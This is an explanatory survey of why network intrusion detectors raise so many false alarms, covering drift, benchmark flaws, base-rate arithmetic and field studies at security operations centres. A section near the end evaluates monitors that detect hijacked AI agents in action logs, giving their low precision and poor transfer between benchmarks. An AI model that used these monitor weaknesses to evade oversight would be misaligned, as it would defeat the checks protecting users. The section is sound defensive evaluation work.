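Cleaning the data also causes problems. Gates and Taylor describe an automatic method, by Barbará and colleagues, that keeps only connections matching patterns found on three different days, assuming that attacks will not persist. This should remove a one-off break-in, but it can leave in scanning, which goes on every day, and the traffic of an intruder who got in a month earlier, which may also be daily. The method also removes harmless activity that happens less often, such as a monthly backup, which the detector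 will then flag as new. Simulated data avoid the contamination but have well-documented flaws, including too little variety in the harmless traffic.

A site also cannot simply use a model of normal traffic built at another site. Paxson's measurements in the 1990s showed that traffic varied so much between sites and over time that no site was typical. Maxion and Tan later generated artificial datasets that differed in regularity, and found that regularity strongly affected a detector's performance. They warned against using a detector on data much more or less regular than its training data.

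### Drift

A model that fits a network well when it is installed gradually stops fitting it. Administrators install patches, staff bring in new devices, and programs acting for users, now including AI agents, produce new patterns of harmless traffic. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, call this normality shift. In a dataset of traffic recorded from 2006 to 2015, they found two sharp shifts, in 2011 and 2014, with slower change in between. One feature in the data records alerts from a separate intrusion detector. One alert code never appeared before 2011, accompanied about 15% of the traffic that year, and was gone by 2014. The change may have come from that detector's rules as much as from the network's users, but a model trained on the earlier years would score it as equally anomalous in either case.

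*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes data drift from concept drift. In data drift, people do the same things as before but in different proportions. In concept drift, the behaviours themselves change, sometimes without any visible change in the overall distribution. If a company stops using a remote-control program in March and an intruder starts using it in April, the traffic may look the same as before even though it is now malicious.

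Concept drift is harder to spot than data drift, but both can cause false alarms. If a detector often flags normal video calls as anomalies and the number of video calls doubles, its false positive rate rises even though no new kind of traffic has appeared on the network.

The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent traffic, but a new harmless pattern and a new attack both look like departures from the old model. Han and colleagues explain that an anomaly detector cannot distinguish them, so a person has to label at least some of the new data before the model can safely learn from it. Their method picks out the samples that contribute most to the shift, so analysts have fewer to label. For the network detector, they estimate that 5,000 labelled flows a year are enough.

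The benefit of adaptation does not last long. After the detector was adapted to 2011 traffic, its area under the ROC curve was 0.88 for that year but 0.75 for 2013. Ordinary retraining did slightly worse, with 0.85 for 2011 and 0.72 for 2013.

Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, show how a change in traffic can increase false alarms. Their detector learns from labelled examples of both harmless and hostile traffic. It wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless traffic on one part of a public test dataset and 20.6% on another part with different traffic, while its detection rate fell from nearly 100% to 40%. If one event in a thousand were an attack, precision would drop from 6.6% to 0.2%. After adaptation, the false positive rate was 2.2% and the detection rate 98.8%.

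That dataset covers five days on a simulated network, so its "drift" is an abrupt difference between batches of traffic. Drift on real networks may be less harmful. Zha and colleagues also tested their detector on traffic from a large company's public services, where the model they had not updated flagged 3.3% of harmless traffic in the older data but only 1.6% in the newer data, although its detection rate fell from 95% to 89%.

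Updating a model can also make it less accurate on older traffic. The adapted model did better on the company's recent traffic, with a false positive rate of 0.8% and a detection rate of 98%, but it now flagged about 20% of the harmless older traffic. This loss of earlier learning, known as catastrophic forgetting, matters because old patterns often come back, for example at the end of the financial year.

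### The closed-world assumption

Sommer and Paxson asked why nearly all the intrusion detection systems in use relied on signatures, even though researchers had published many anomaly detectors and machine learning had succeeded at recommending products, filtering spam and reading printed text. They argued that intrusion detection is a different kind of task from these others.

Learning algorithms are good at deciding which known examples a new item most resembles. A program that reads printed letters, for instance, is trained on many examples of each letter and finds the closest match for a new shape. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic. Since it has not been trained on the attacks it is meant to detect, it must treat everything that does not resemble its training data as suspect, which is reasonable only if those data cover everything normal. Sommer and Paxson call this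 the closed-world assumption. An anomaly detector therefore needs a nearly perfect model of normal traffic, while a classifier with examples of two classes needs only enough data to tell them apart.

(Other authors use the term differently. For Rimmer and colleagues, a closed-world detector is one that expects only types of attack it has already seen, which makes anomaly detection open-world by definition.)

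Sommer and Paxson therefore expected machine learning to be more useful for finding variants of known attacks than for finding new ones. They also pointed out that mistakes matter more in intrusion detection than in many other uses of machine learning. A poor book recommendation does a shop little harm, and a spelling checker can correct letters that a text-recognition program misreads, but checking a possible intrusion takes an analyst's time. Attackers also have far more reason to deceive a detector than anyone has to deceive a bookshop's software. Tan and colleagues had shown in 2002 that an attacker can find the blind spots of a detector on a single computer and alter an attack so that the detector misses it.

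More recent experiments support the point about similarity, at least for classifiers. In *SAFE-NID*, Matejek, Gehani and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to recognise attacks in individual packets, but left some categories of attack out of the training data. The networks were more than 99% accurate on familiar traffic but correctly classified less than 1% of the packets from the missing categories. They assigned the unfamiliar packets to familiar classes instead.

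Matejek and colleagues then added a second model, which learns how the first represents each familiar class in its internal layers. If a packet's representation is improbable for the class the first model assigned to it, the second model marks the packet as unfamiliar, and the system can send it for investigation. On two public datasets, this method detected the missing categories with an area under the ROC curve of more than 0.97.

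This improves on a classifier that misses nearly everything new, and it shows that a model can find outliers without having seen any in training. It does not meet the precision requirement on its own. A model with an area of 0.97 could catch 85% of novel packets while flagging 5% of familiar ones. These tests had between 600 and 2,000 familiar packets for every novel one, and with one novel packet per thousand familiar ones, those rates give a precision below 2%. The second model also responds to harmless changes, not only to new attacks. Matejek and colleagues present this as an advantage, since either can make the classifier's verdict unreliable, but an analyst still has to find out which one occurred. They did not test the model against attackers who know how it works.

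### The semantic gap

A detector can correctly identify unusual traffic without establishing whether it is an attack, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap. A typical report might state that a computer's web traffic did not match its profile, which may be true but gives the network's operator nothing to act on.

Lecture slides from Stanford University based on their argument give two examples. In the first, an account fails to log in 10,000 times. Someone may be guessing passwords, or the owner may have changed the password and forgotten to update a script. In the second, a former employee's name appears in a request for an authorisation code. This could be an insider threat, a failure to close the account, or a typing mistake by someone with a similar username. In each example, the traffic can be identical whichever explanation is true, so even an accurate model of the traffic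 can't identify the cause. An analyst would settle the first case by asking the account's owner.

Whether an activity is acceptable also depends on the site. Gates and Taylor use the example of peer-to-peer file sharing, which is normal on a university network but may break the rules on a military one. The same detector raising the same alarms can therefore have a high false positive rate at one site and a low rate at the other.

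Sommer and Paxson argued that designers must demonstrate, not just assert, that a detector will learn a site's rules from its traffic. They added that these rules are seldom precise. A site might tolerate file sharing as long as the content is appropriate and the volume unobtrusive, without anyone having written down what "appropriate" or "unobtrusive" means. Training traffic also includes violations, because some people break the rules every day.

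Gates and Taylor doubt that administrators have time to work all this out, given how many known threats they already face. They also complain that researchers tolerate too many false alarms, and quote one study of activity on single computers that reported a false-alarm rate of "only 4.6%". At Axelsson's installation, that rate would produce 4,600 false alarms a day.

Some of their other criticisms go too far. They say researchers assume that traffic never changes, but they infer this mainly from papers that do not discuss retraining, and they concede that most detection algorithms allow for some variation. Denning, whose work they were challenging, had already proposed giving more weight to recent behaviour. Their case is strongest against the assumption that unusual activity is malicious, where they cite studies published over a span of fifteen years.

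### Narrower detectors

None of these critics concluded that researchers should abandon anomaly detection. Sommer and Paxson advised designers to start with a particular kind of attack and choose features for which they can explain why the attack would look unusual.

The Stanford University slides give the example of a detector for attacks on web applications. It examines the values that visitors send to a program on a web server and models, among other things, their length and characters. An attack that overflows a program's memory has to send its own code plus padding, so the value is unusually long. An attack that tries to reach forbidden folders contains unusually many dots and slashes. These attacks vary too much in detail for signatures to catch, but they share these traits, and harmless values are far more regular than network traffic as a whole. The slides contrast this detector with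 one that looks for unusual byte frequencies in packets, and question the basis for the idea that attacks have them.

Gates and Taylor similarly recommend that researchers decide which malicious activities they want to find and then ask which traces of those would be unusual. Rimmer and colleagues see the field moving this way, with separate detectors for networks of hijacked computers, traffic floods, and data theft by intruders who stay for months. Designers can also add up traffic over an hour or a day, which gives a steadier baseline but hides small events.

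Building a narrow detector is a good reply to the claim that normal traffic cannot be modelled at all. A designer does not need a complete model to recognise a web request with 5,000 characters in a field meant for a postcode. But a narrow detector lacks part of what made anomaly detection attractive. It can find a new attack of a kind its designer had in mind, though Rimmer and colleagues think it quite unlikely to generalise to other kinds. Encryption can also hide the content the detector needs, unless the detector reads the server's own logs, as the web detector does.

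It is difficult to establish how well such detectors work in commercial products. Rimmer and colleagues report that commercial platforms very rarely use anomaly detection by itself. Detectors with manageable error rates are reportedly spreading in industry, but makers rarely publish how these detectors work, so outside researchers cannot compare them.

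## What benchmark results say about precision in use

Makers of commercial detectors publish little, so most public evidence about accuracy comes from academic benchmarks, which are recorded datasets that label each flow as harmless or as an attack. Detectors score very high on them. Alemayehu and colleagues separately tested a small neural network that forms part of their flood detector. It classified 99.56% of test cases correctly, and 98.9% of its alarms were right. On a network where one event in a thousand belonged to an attack, about 85% of its alarms would be false.

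Both figures come from the same two rates. The network caught 99.81% of attacks ($T$) and flagged 0.56% of harmless events ($F$). Putting these into the precision formula gives:

| Share of events that are attacks | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 33.6% (the test set) | 98.9% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 64% | 0.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 5.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 560 |

Some of this gap comes from the choice of threshold. The complete detector, which adds a decision tree, has a precision of 14% at a base rate of one attack in 1,000. With a stricter threshold, its precision rises to 79%, while the share of attacks it misses rises only from 0.08% to 0.11%. Alemayehu and colleagues conclude that the threshold matters far more than the choice of model.

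But the calculation also assumes that $T$ and $F$ would be the same on a working network as in the test, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

### From DARPA to CIC-IDS2017

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the DARPA evaluations in 1998 and 1999. In *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, Haines, Rossey and Lippmann described both the background traffic and the attacks as realistic. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh called the project "significant and monumental" but argued that questionable methods may have biased its results. He also complained that the evaluators had published little about how they validated their data. Precision depends on the false positive rate, which is measured only on harmless traffic, and outsiders could not tell how closely that traffic resembled a real network's.

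The data nevertheless stayed in use. The 1998 recordings were turned into a table of connections, KDD 99, for a 1999 contest, and other researchers later produced a cleaned version, NSL-KDD. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists both among the benchmarks still in wide use and warns that every benchmark it lists has documented flaws.

CIC-IDS2017, a newer and popular dataset, contains five days of traffic from a purpose-built network. *ConCap* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2025) traces the dataset's history. Engelen and colleagues found serious errors in it in 2021, particularly in the labels, and researchers released corrected versions of CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor in 2022. Two independent re-examinations found that the errors change detectors' measured performance. The paper that introduced the dataset had 1,600 citations in late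 2022 and 4,200 two years later, so most came after the first critique. A 2024 study found "bad design smells" in most of the datasets that earlier research had used.

### Too many attacks

The three test sets used by Alemayehu and colleagues contain between 17% and 97% attacks. When attacks are this common, a detector can score well even if it cannot tell attacks from normal traffic. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026) tests ways of finding the encrypted traffic between malware and the people controlling it. About 55% of its cases are positive, and a rule that flags everything gets an F1-score of 0.71. The best detector gets 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

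The share of attacks in a test set can also be an accident of how researchers assemble the data. Youssef (2026), in *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks*, arranged the same 1.6 million CIC-IDS2017 records in two different orders and each time used the last 15% as the test set. Attacks made up 68% of one test set and 25% of the other, and the two detectors swapped ranks. On the 78,000 records that both test sets contained, the same detector came out ahead with both orders, so the reversal had come from which records were in each test set.

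This fault is the easiest to fix, because precision can be recalculated for a realistic base rate. The other faults distort $T$ and $F$ themselves, so no formula can correct for them.

### Wrong labels

All 62 recordings in the study of encrypted malware traffic are labelled "Cobalt Strike", the name of a tool that attackers use to control machines they have broken into. In 20 of them, no encrypted flow goes to any address on the list of known control servers. If the malware was using an address missing from the list, a correct detection would be counted as a false positive. The study also found that 13 destinations labelled as harmless, which account for 11% of all the flows, are in the same small blocks of addresses as known control servers.

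Wrong labels do more damage when a detector learns from them. *X-WAD* (2026) examines why its web-attack detector missed so many attacks, including a request that plainly tried to read a server's password file. About 13.8% of the dataset had the wrong label. The supposedly normal training data contained attacks, which the detector had learned to treat as ordinary.

Measuring a very low false positive rate requires extremely accurate labels. Suppose one in 1,000 flows labeled harmless is really an attack, and the detector catches all of these. Its measured false positive rate will be at least 0.1%, even if it never flags a harmless flow. Labeling errors can also make a detector look better than it is, because if a model is trained and tested on data with the same systematic mistakes, repeating them counts as correct.

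Verkerken and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their tool, ConCap, runs each attack in an isolated group of simulated machines where the attacking machine does nothing else, so all of the recorded traffic belongs to the attack and can be labeled as such. The harmless traffic, which determines $F$, still has to come from an existing dataset or a real network.

### Clues from the test set-up

A detector can also score well by recognising details of the laboratory setup instead of the attacks themselves. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, examined a dataset of 3.6 million flows from a test network of internet-connected devices. A single machine produced 99.5% of the attack flows, excluding one category in which the attacker intercepts other machines' traffic. The experimenters had also recorded each type of attack in a separate period, so the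 date alone was a strong clue to the type of attack.

Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model on different sets of features. A model built from decision trees had a macro F1-score of 92.6% with 55 features that describe only how a flow behaves, such as its size and timing. Adding timestamps raised the score to 99.3% and the detection rate for the interception attacks from 36% to 99.5%. None of that improvement would carry over to a real network, where attacks do not follow the experiment's schedule.

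The results are more worrying for DNS beaconing, a quieter attack in which an infected machine stays in touch with its controller through small, regular requests that look like ordinary address look-ups. Three of the four models caught 27.8% of these flows when they had every feature except timestamps, but none caught any from behavioural features alone. Roy and Minu think the models had memorised the attacker's address, but the experiment does not prove this because the behavioural features also leave out ports and protocol details.

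Removing addresses and timestamps is sensible but may not be enough. In one of their datasets, Alemayehu and colleagues found that a decision tree using only twelve identifying columns, such as ports and sequence numbers, reached an F1-score of 99.9%. They removed such columns from all their data, but in another dataset their tree still relied on a feature that was supposed to measure the time between packets. Its values were far too large for that, and it behaved like a record of when the experimenters had captured the traffic.

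### Training and testing on the same traffic

Researchers often shuffle a dataset, train on most of it and test on the rest. Flows from the same attack can be almost identical, so shuffling puts near-copies of the training data into the test set. In one dataset that Alemayehu and colleagues checked, 99.8% of the test records also appeared in the training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) removed 384,746 exact duplicates from the corrected CIC-IDS2017, or 18% of its usable flows.

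The effect of shuffling on the scores varies. Roy and Minu found that shuffling raised the detection rate by up to 14 percentage points compared with keeping each recording whole, but it also produced more false alarms and hardly changed the macro F1-score. On two of the datasets used by Alemayehu and colleagues, the choice between shuffled records and consecutive blocks changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, because single records were so easy to classify.

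Zaro trained three models on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and tested them on the latest 30%. The models still caught between 96% and 99.8% of known attacks, but their false positive rates rose from about 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. When attacks are rare, an increase from 1% to 1.6% cuts the odds that an alarm is real by more than a third. The rates rose even though the later traffic came from the same network in the same week.

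CIC-IDS2017 does not allow a much stricter chronological test. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) reports that each attack family in the dataset occurred on a single day and lasted between 20 minutes and 7 hours. Splitting the data by day would therefore remove whole families from the training set.

#### Moving to another network

Testing on a separate dataset avoids this overlap, and accuracy can fall sharply as a result. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) used two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was 95.1% accurate on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% accurate on TON_IoT when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. When it was trained on one and tested on the other, its accuracy was 38% in one direction and 40% in the other.

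Another model, logistic regression, scored higher, with 78% accuracy when it moved from UNSW-NB15 to TON_IoT, but a detector that flagged everything would have done just as well, because about 78% of the test cases were attacks. The reported scores imply that logistic regression also flagged practically all the harmless cases.

Judging by its scores in the same direction, the random forest flagged 38% of attacks and 62% of harmless cases, so an alarm made an attack less likely. Differences in traffic may not fully explain a result that far below chance. The two datasets share only seven features, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that losing the others probably hurt performance. A mismatch in how the datasets encode protocols could also produce systematic errors. The experiment shows that a detector's score on one dataset can be a worthless guide to its performance on another, but it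 probably exaggerates how badly a carefully transferred detector would do.

### New kinds of attack

Most benchmark tests contain only attack types that were also in the training data, so they cannot show whether a detector finds new ones. Zaro removed one of six families at a time from the training data, retrained the models and tested them on the missing family. The threshold always aimed at a false positive rate of 1%. These are the average detection rates over five repetitions:

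| Detector | Known families | Missing family |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 76% |
| XGBoost (another method using decision trees) | 100% | 40% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 26% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 23% |
| Isolation forest, trained only on harmless traffic | – | 10.5% |
| Autoencoder, trained only on harmless traffic | – | 4.6% |

The last two, which are anomaly detectors in the strict sense, did worst. If one flow in 1,000 belonged to a new attack, the autoencoder's precision would be about 0.5%, compared with 7% for the random forest. Yet the area under the autoencoder's ROC curve averaged 0.90, because it ranked attacks above most harmless flows. The threshold was set at the score exceeded by only 1% of harmless flows, and few attacks scored that high.

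The averages hide large differences between repetitions. The transformer caught 88% of botnet flows (traffic from hijacked computers) in one repetition and none in the other four, depending on which flows happened to be in its training sample. Each test had only 221 botnet flows, so the figures for that family are unreliable. On a second dataset, the random forest caught 83% of the missing families and the convolutional network caught 28.5%.

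How new an attack looks to a detector depends on the attacks in its training data. All four classifiers caught every unseen distributed flood, probably because they had trained on similar floods from single sources. Alemayehu and colleagues' decision tree similarly caught 97% of floods on a day when 89% of the attack records came from families it had not seen.

Zaro originally planned to simulate new attacks by altering known ones, a common shortcut. The models still caught at least 91% of attacks after moderate alterations, so this test would have overstated their ability to detect new attacks.

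A high overall score can hide a complete failure to detect attacks. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) left two attack families out of the training data and then tested for them. The models detected none of the 159 attack flows, but their weighted F1-score stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test traffic was harmless. Even with a realistic base rate, a test is uninformative if the researchers report the wrong measure.

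### The same faults in detectors of hijacked AI agents

Detecting hijacked AI agents is a much newer problem, but its benchmarks have many of the same weaknesses. In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacking in records of agents' actions, such as sending an email or making a payment. The same base-rate arithmetic applies to these records, although they are not network data. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test on a second source of data.

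In their own tests, replacing ordinary harmless sessions with hard ones cut one detector's precision to a third. With ordinary sessions alone, the base rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.6% to lower precision as much. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the harmless cases were, even if the base rate is realistic.

Abbasi and colleagues also trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic sessions, and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. All five performed close to chance, with ROC areas between 0.47 and 0.52. One of them, a text classifier, had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, where it could exploit differences in wording between the categories. For instance, the string "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary training sessions but only 5% of attacked ones.

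A monitor called AlignmentCheck did much better on AgentDojo. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, and it was not trained on either benchmark. Its ROC area was 0.93, but its precision at a 2% attack rate was only about 10% with an open model. With a commercial model, precision was 32% on AgentDojo and 5% on AgentDrift.

### How low a false positive rate can a test establish?

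Even a test without any of these faults needs a huge amount of harmless traffic to establish a tiny false positive rate. Suppose a detector examines $n$ independent harmless events and flags none of them. If its true false positive rate is $F$, the probability of this happening is $(1-F)^n$. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of $F$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

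The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A test with no false alarms on 1,000 harmless events therefore shows only that $F$ is probably below 0.3%.

Abbasi and colleagues tested a text classifier that flagged none of 825 harmless AgentDrift sessions at a threshold that caught 76% of attacks. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.36% for its false positive rate, and their own, slightly more cautious calculation gives 0.4%. If one session in 1,000 were attacked, the classifier's precision could be from about 17% to 100%.

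Showing that a detector meets Axelsson's requirement of one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events would take about 300,000 harmless events if it raised no false alarms, or about 470,000 if it raised one. Zaro used 40,000 harmless test flows in each repetition. Even a detector that flagged none of them could have a true false-alarm rate of one in 13,000. At a detection rate of 70%, that would mean a precision of about 16% in Axelsson's installation.

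These numbers assume independent events, but neighbouring flows are not independent. Alemayehu and colleagues estimated that, for measuring accuracy, 306,051 of their test cases from one day carried only as much information as about 1,900 independent ones. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 1,900 independent harmless events, the test could only show that its false-positive rate was below about one in 630. Their improved precision of 79% is similarly uncertain because it rests on only about 11 false alarms among 42,623 harmless cases. More flows from the same few recordings would add little information. A convincing test needs harmless traffic from many days and machines, and someone has to check that it is harmless.

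## What security teams find when they check their alarms

Working security teams can supply alarms that were raised by real traffic and checked by people who know the network, which benchmarks lack, but few teams publish their records. The most detailed public account, *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research centre at the University of Illinois. It analyses 115,617,526 network alerts from April 2018 to July 2022. In the later part of that period, about one alert in 13,000 belonged to an attack that succeeded.

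NCSA has more than 17,000 users and a nine-person security operations centre, which monitors the network and responds to intrusions. The alerts come from Zeek, a widely used monitoring program, running rules the team has customised.

The team received an average of 134,738 alerts a day before a gap in the records in late 2020, and 24,965 a day after it. In between, the team had installed a router that automatically blocks addresses responsible for certain high-confidence alerts. The router probably didn't cause the whole drop, because the team had also improved its rules and the earlier average includes a wave of scanning by a botnet in 2018. The router handled 44.9% of the later alerts by itself, which left about 13,764 a day for nine people.

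### Four kinds of alert

Yang and colleagues defined four kinds of alert and sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period into them. The shares below describe only those alerts, not all 115 million.

| Kind | Meaning | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | The attacker got in or caused damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | The attacker tried and failed | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
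| Benign trigger | The rule matched correctly, but the activity has a legitimate explanation | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| False positive | The system mistook harmless activity for an attack | Not counted | – |
| Unknown | Nobody could establish the cause | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

In everyday use, "false positive" can cover everything in this table except the first row. The share of the same alerts that were false depends on what counts as a correct alarm. It is 99.99% if only successful attacks count, 73% or less if failed attempts count too, and at most 24% if any correct match with a rule counts. An analyst looking for intruders will care about the first figure, while someone who writes rules can fairly cite the last.

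Better rules alone would not remove most of the benign triggers. About 2.7 million came from outside security companies that help NCSA test its defences. Most of these were checks for a serious flaw in a program called Log4j, and such tests are meant to look like attacks. Another 1.4 million came from partner organisations running websites under their own names on NCSA's machines, which a rule flags as a possible sign of a break-in. The count of benign triggers is slightly inflated because it includes 2.6 million notices of logging failures, which had nothing to do with suspicious activity.

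Sorting the alerts took a lot of manual work with two of the centre's analysts, partly because the team had not documented all its exceptions. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a team member had set up to test the blocking router.

The figure for attack attempts is a minimum, since it includes only those that the router blocked. Nearly 97% of these were scans. As at Lawrence Berkeley, precision depends heavily on whether scans count as attacks, and few analysts would want to investigate every scan.

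The 0.01% figure also depends heavily on one intrusion, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts tied to successful attacks. Two other attacks produced the remaining 13. Without that intrusion, the share would have been about one in 1.1 million, even though the number of successful attacks detected over the 19 months would have fallen only from three to two.

### How the attacks came to light

The noisy intrusion began at 03:42 one morning in November 2021, when an attacker got into a database server through an account that had no password. Two minutes later, the attacker downloaded three files. Neither action raised an alert. The intrusion set off its first alert when the server began scanning other machines, trying 250 of them within five seconds. More than a thousand alerts followed, but it was 07:11 before an analyst recognised the attack and cut off the server. The same attacker had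 scanned the network on five days about a month earlier, setting off an alert each time, but those alerts looked no different from the many thousands of others about scans.

NCSA recorded eleven successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. The team found seven of them through Zeek's alerts. Account owners reported two more, and the team learned of the last two through other tools or outside contacts, such as a mailing list for network administrators. The four that the network alerts missed involved stolen credentials, a data leak, phishing emails and unauthorised cryptocurrency mining.

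Seven of the eleven attackers had entered through existing user accounts, which is hard to spot at a centre whose researchers log in from all over the world. Zeek mostly detected what intruders did afterwards, and this sometimes exposed even new attacks. One intruder used a previously unknown vulnerability and then started scanning, which set off 18 of that day's 124,154 alerts.

Seven out of eleven is a detection rate of 64%, but with so few attacks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 89%. The true rate may also be lower, because the eleven include only attacks that somebody eventually discovered.

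These results come from one unusual site, where parts of the network are deliberately open to outside researchers, and Yang and colleagues do not expect them to hold everywhere. The alerts also came mostly from written rules, so they cannot be used to measure how precise a learned anomaly detector would be. The false positive rate is unknown too, because nobody counted the harmless events that raised no alert. But the same harmless activity would probably trigger a learned detector, since a penetration test is unusual traffic as well as a match for many rules.

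### What analysts mean by a false positive

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. One respondent said that one in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

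The title of the study by Alahmadi and colleagues comes from a lead analyst who estimated in conversation that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The study concluded that most of these alarms were benign triggers. A typical rule correctly detects outdated versions of Java, but many companies know they have old versions and keep them because other software depends on them. The distinction between false positives and benign triggers may explain why analysts in an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues complained about the number of alerts but did not consider false positives a major problem.

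Some alarms do not fit neatly into either category. One company sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for an attack on its database, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The rule matched the words it was written to detect, but no security event had occurred. The team could not switch the rule off because it might also catch a real attack.

Analysts often need information that isn't in the traffic to tell a benign trigger from an attack. One analyst described a sudden flood of unfamiliar network messages that turned out to come from a newly installed security tool. The networking team, which sat next to the security team, didn't know about it either.

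Microsoft's security software similarly lets customers' analysts grade an incident, meaning a group of related alerts, as a true positive, a false positive or a benign positive (Freitas and Gharib, 2024, *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*). Freitas and Gharib also released a public collection of a million incidents graded by customers, which other researchers can use to build and test systems for sorting alerts.

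### Rules that waste analysts' time

*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) examines the sources of unwanted alerts at a commercial security operations centre and two of its customers, a large educational institution and an IT company. Over 390 days, the centre's rules produced about 30 million alerts. The centre reported 42 incidents, counting only attacks in which at least one step had succeeded.

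The 30 million figure overstates how many alerts analysts had to read, because the researchers put back rules that the centre had suppressed for being too noisy. The more useful finding is that a small minority of rules caused most of the analysts' work. Of the roughly 290,000 rule versions in the collection, only 791 ever raised an alert meant for investigation, and about 80% of those raised less than one a day.

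One noisy rule flagged attempts to reach the administrator's page of ColdFusion, a program for building websites. Most of its alerts concerned machines that did not run ColdFusion and so could not be vulnerable. Even on a machine that did, the alert did not indicate whether the visitor had got in. Teuwen and Zambon suggest also checking the server's reply and raising an alert only if the server granted access.

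They compared 182 rules in six groups to see which design choices mattered:

- In one group, rules that matched the malicious act itself raised 78% fewer alerts than rules that relied on a stand-in, such as the name of a programming tool used by both malware and ordinary software.
- Among nine rules for the Log4j flaw, those that looked for successful attacks raised 36% fewer.
- Limiting how often a rule could repeat itself cut alerts in the Log4j group by 99%. The saving in time is probably smaller, since an analyst can dismiss a run of identical alerts together.
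- Rules written broadly, to catch variants of an attack, caused more work in three of the groups.

An analyst at the centre then rewrote some of the noisiest rules. Over 27 days of live use, the new versions raised 167,245 fewer alerts than the old ones, a drop of 98%. The live trial measured only the number of alerts, so the evidence that the new rules still catch attacks comes from the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, where they detected the same successful attacks as before and ignored some failed ones.

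Teuwen and Zambon measure wasted work by subtracting the number of incidents a rule helped detect from the number of alerts it raised. This method would wrongly count nearly all of the 1,101 alerts from NCSA's database intrusion as false positives.

Teams could cut their workload by deleting rules, but it is hard to know which ones they will need. Ten of the 42 incidents were caught only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, and four only by rules added in the previous week.

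The people who maintain detection rules get much better information about noise than about missed attacks, because a missed attack produces no alert. In *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 of these people and found that they judged rules mainly by the number of alerts and false positives, and got barely any feedback about missed attacks.

Exceptions added to quieten noisy rules can leave lasting gaps in detection. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules for computer logs. Maintainers added exceptions to quieten rules 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force three years later. An attacker with no special privileges could meet 64% of the exceptions based on a file's location or name by choosing a suitable filename.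 These are not network rules, but network teams also use exceptions to quieten noisy rules.

### An experiment with false alarms

Field records cannot easily show how false alarms affect the people who read them, because networks with many false alarms differ from those with few in many other ways. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested the effect on 52 volunteers recruited through a university's computing mailing lists, security office and security courses.

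Each volunteer played a junior analyst and judged "impossible travel" alarms, which go off when someone logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. An alarm might show logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. The cause could be an attack or a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. Volunteers had a guide for deciding whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst.

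One group of volunteers saw 25 true alarms and 25 false ones. The other saw 7 true alarms and 43 false ones, so 86% were false. The volunteers didn't know which group they were in and received no feedback during the main task. The analysis excluded one volunteer who failed an attention check. In the results, sensitivity (the detection rate) and precision describe the volunteers' decisions to escalate an alarm.

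| | 50% false: mean (median) | 86% false: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.78 (0.83) | 0.69 (0.86) |
| Precision | 0.80 (0.80) | 0.42 (0.33) |
| Share of decisions correct | 0.75 (0.74) | 0.76 (0.76) |
| Minutes taken | 13.95 (13.44) | 19.25 (18.76) |

Median precision fell from 0.80 to 0.33, and the median time rose by 40%. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in sensitivity was not. The paper concludes that reducing false alarms to 50% would make analysts substantially more accurate.

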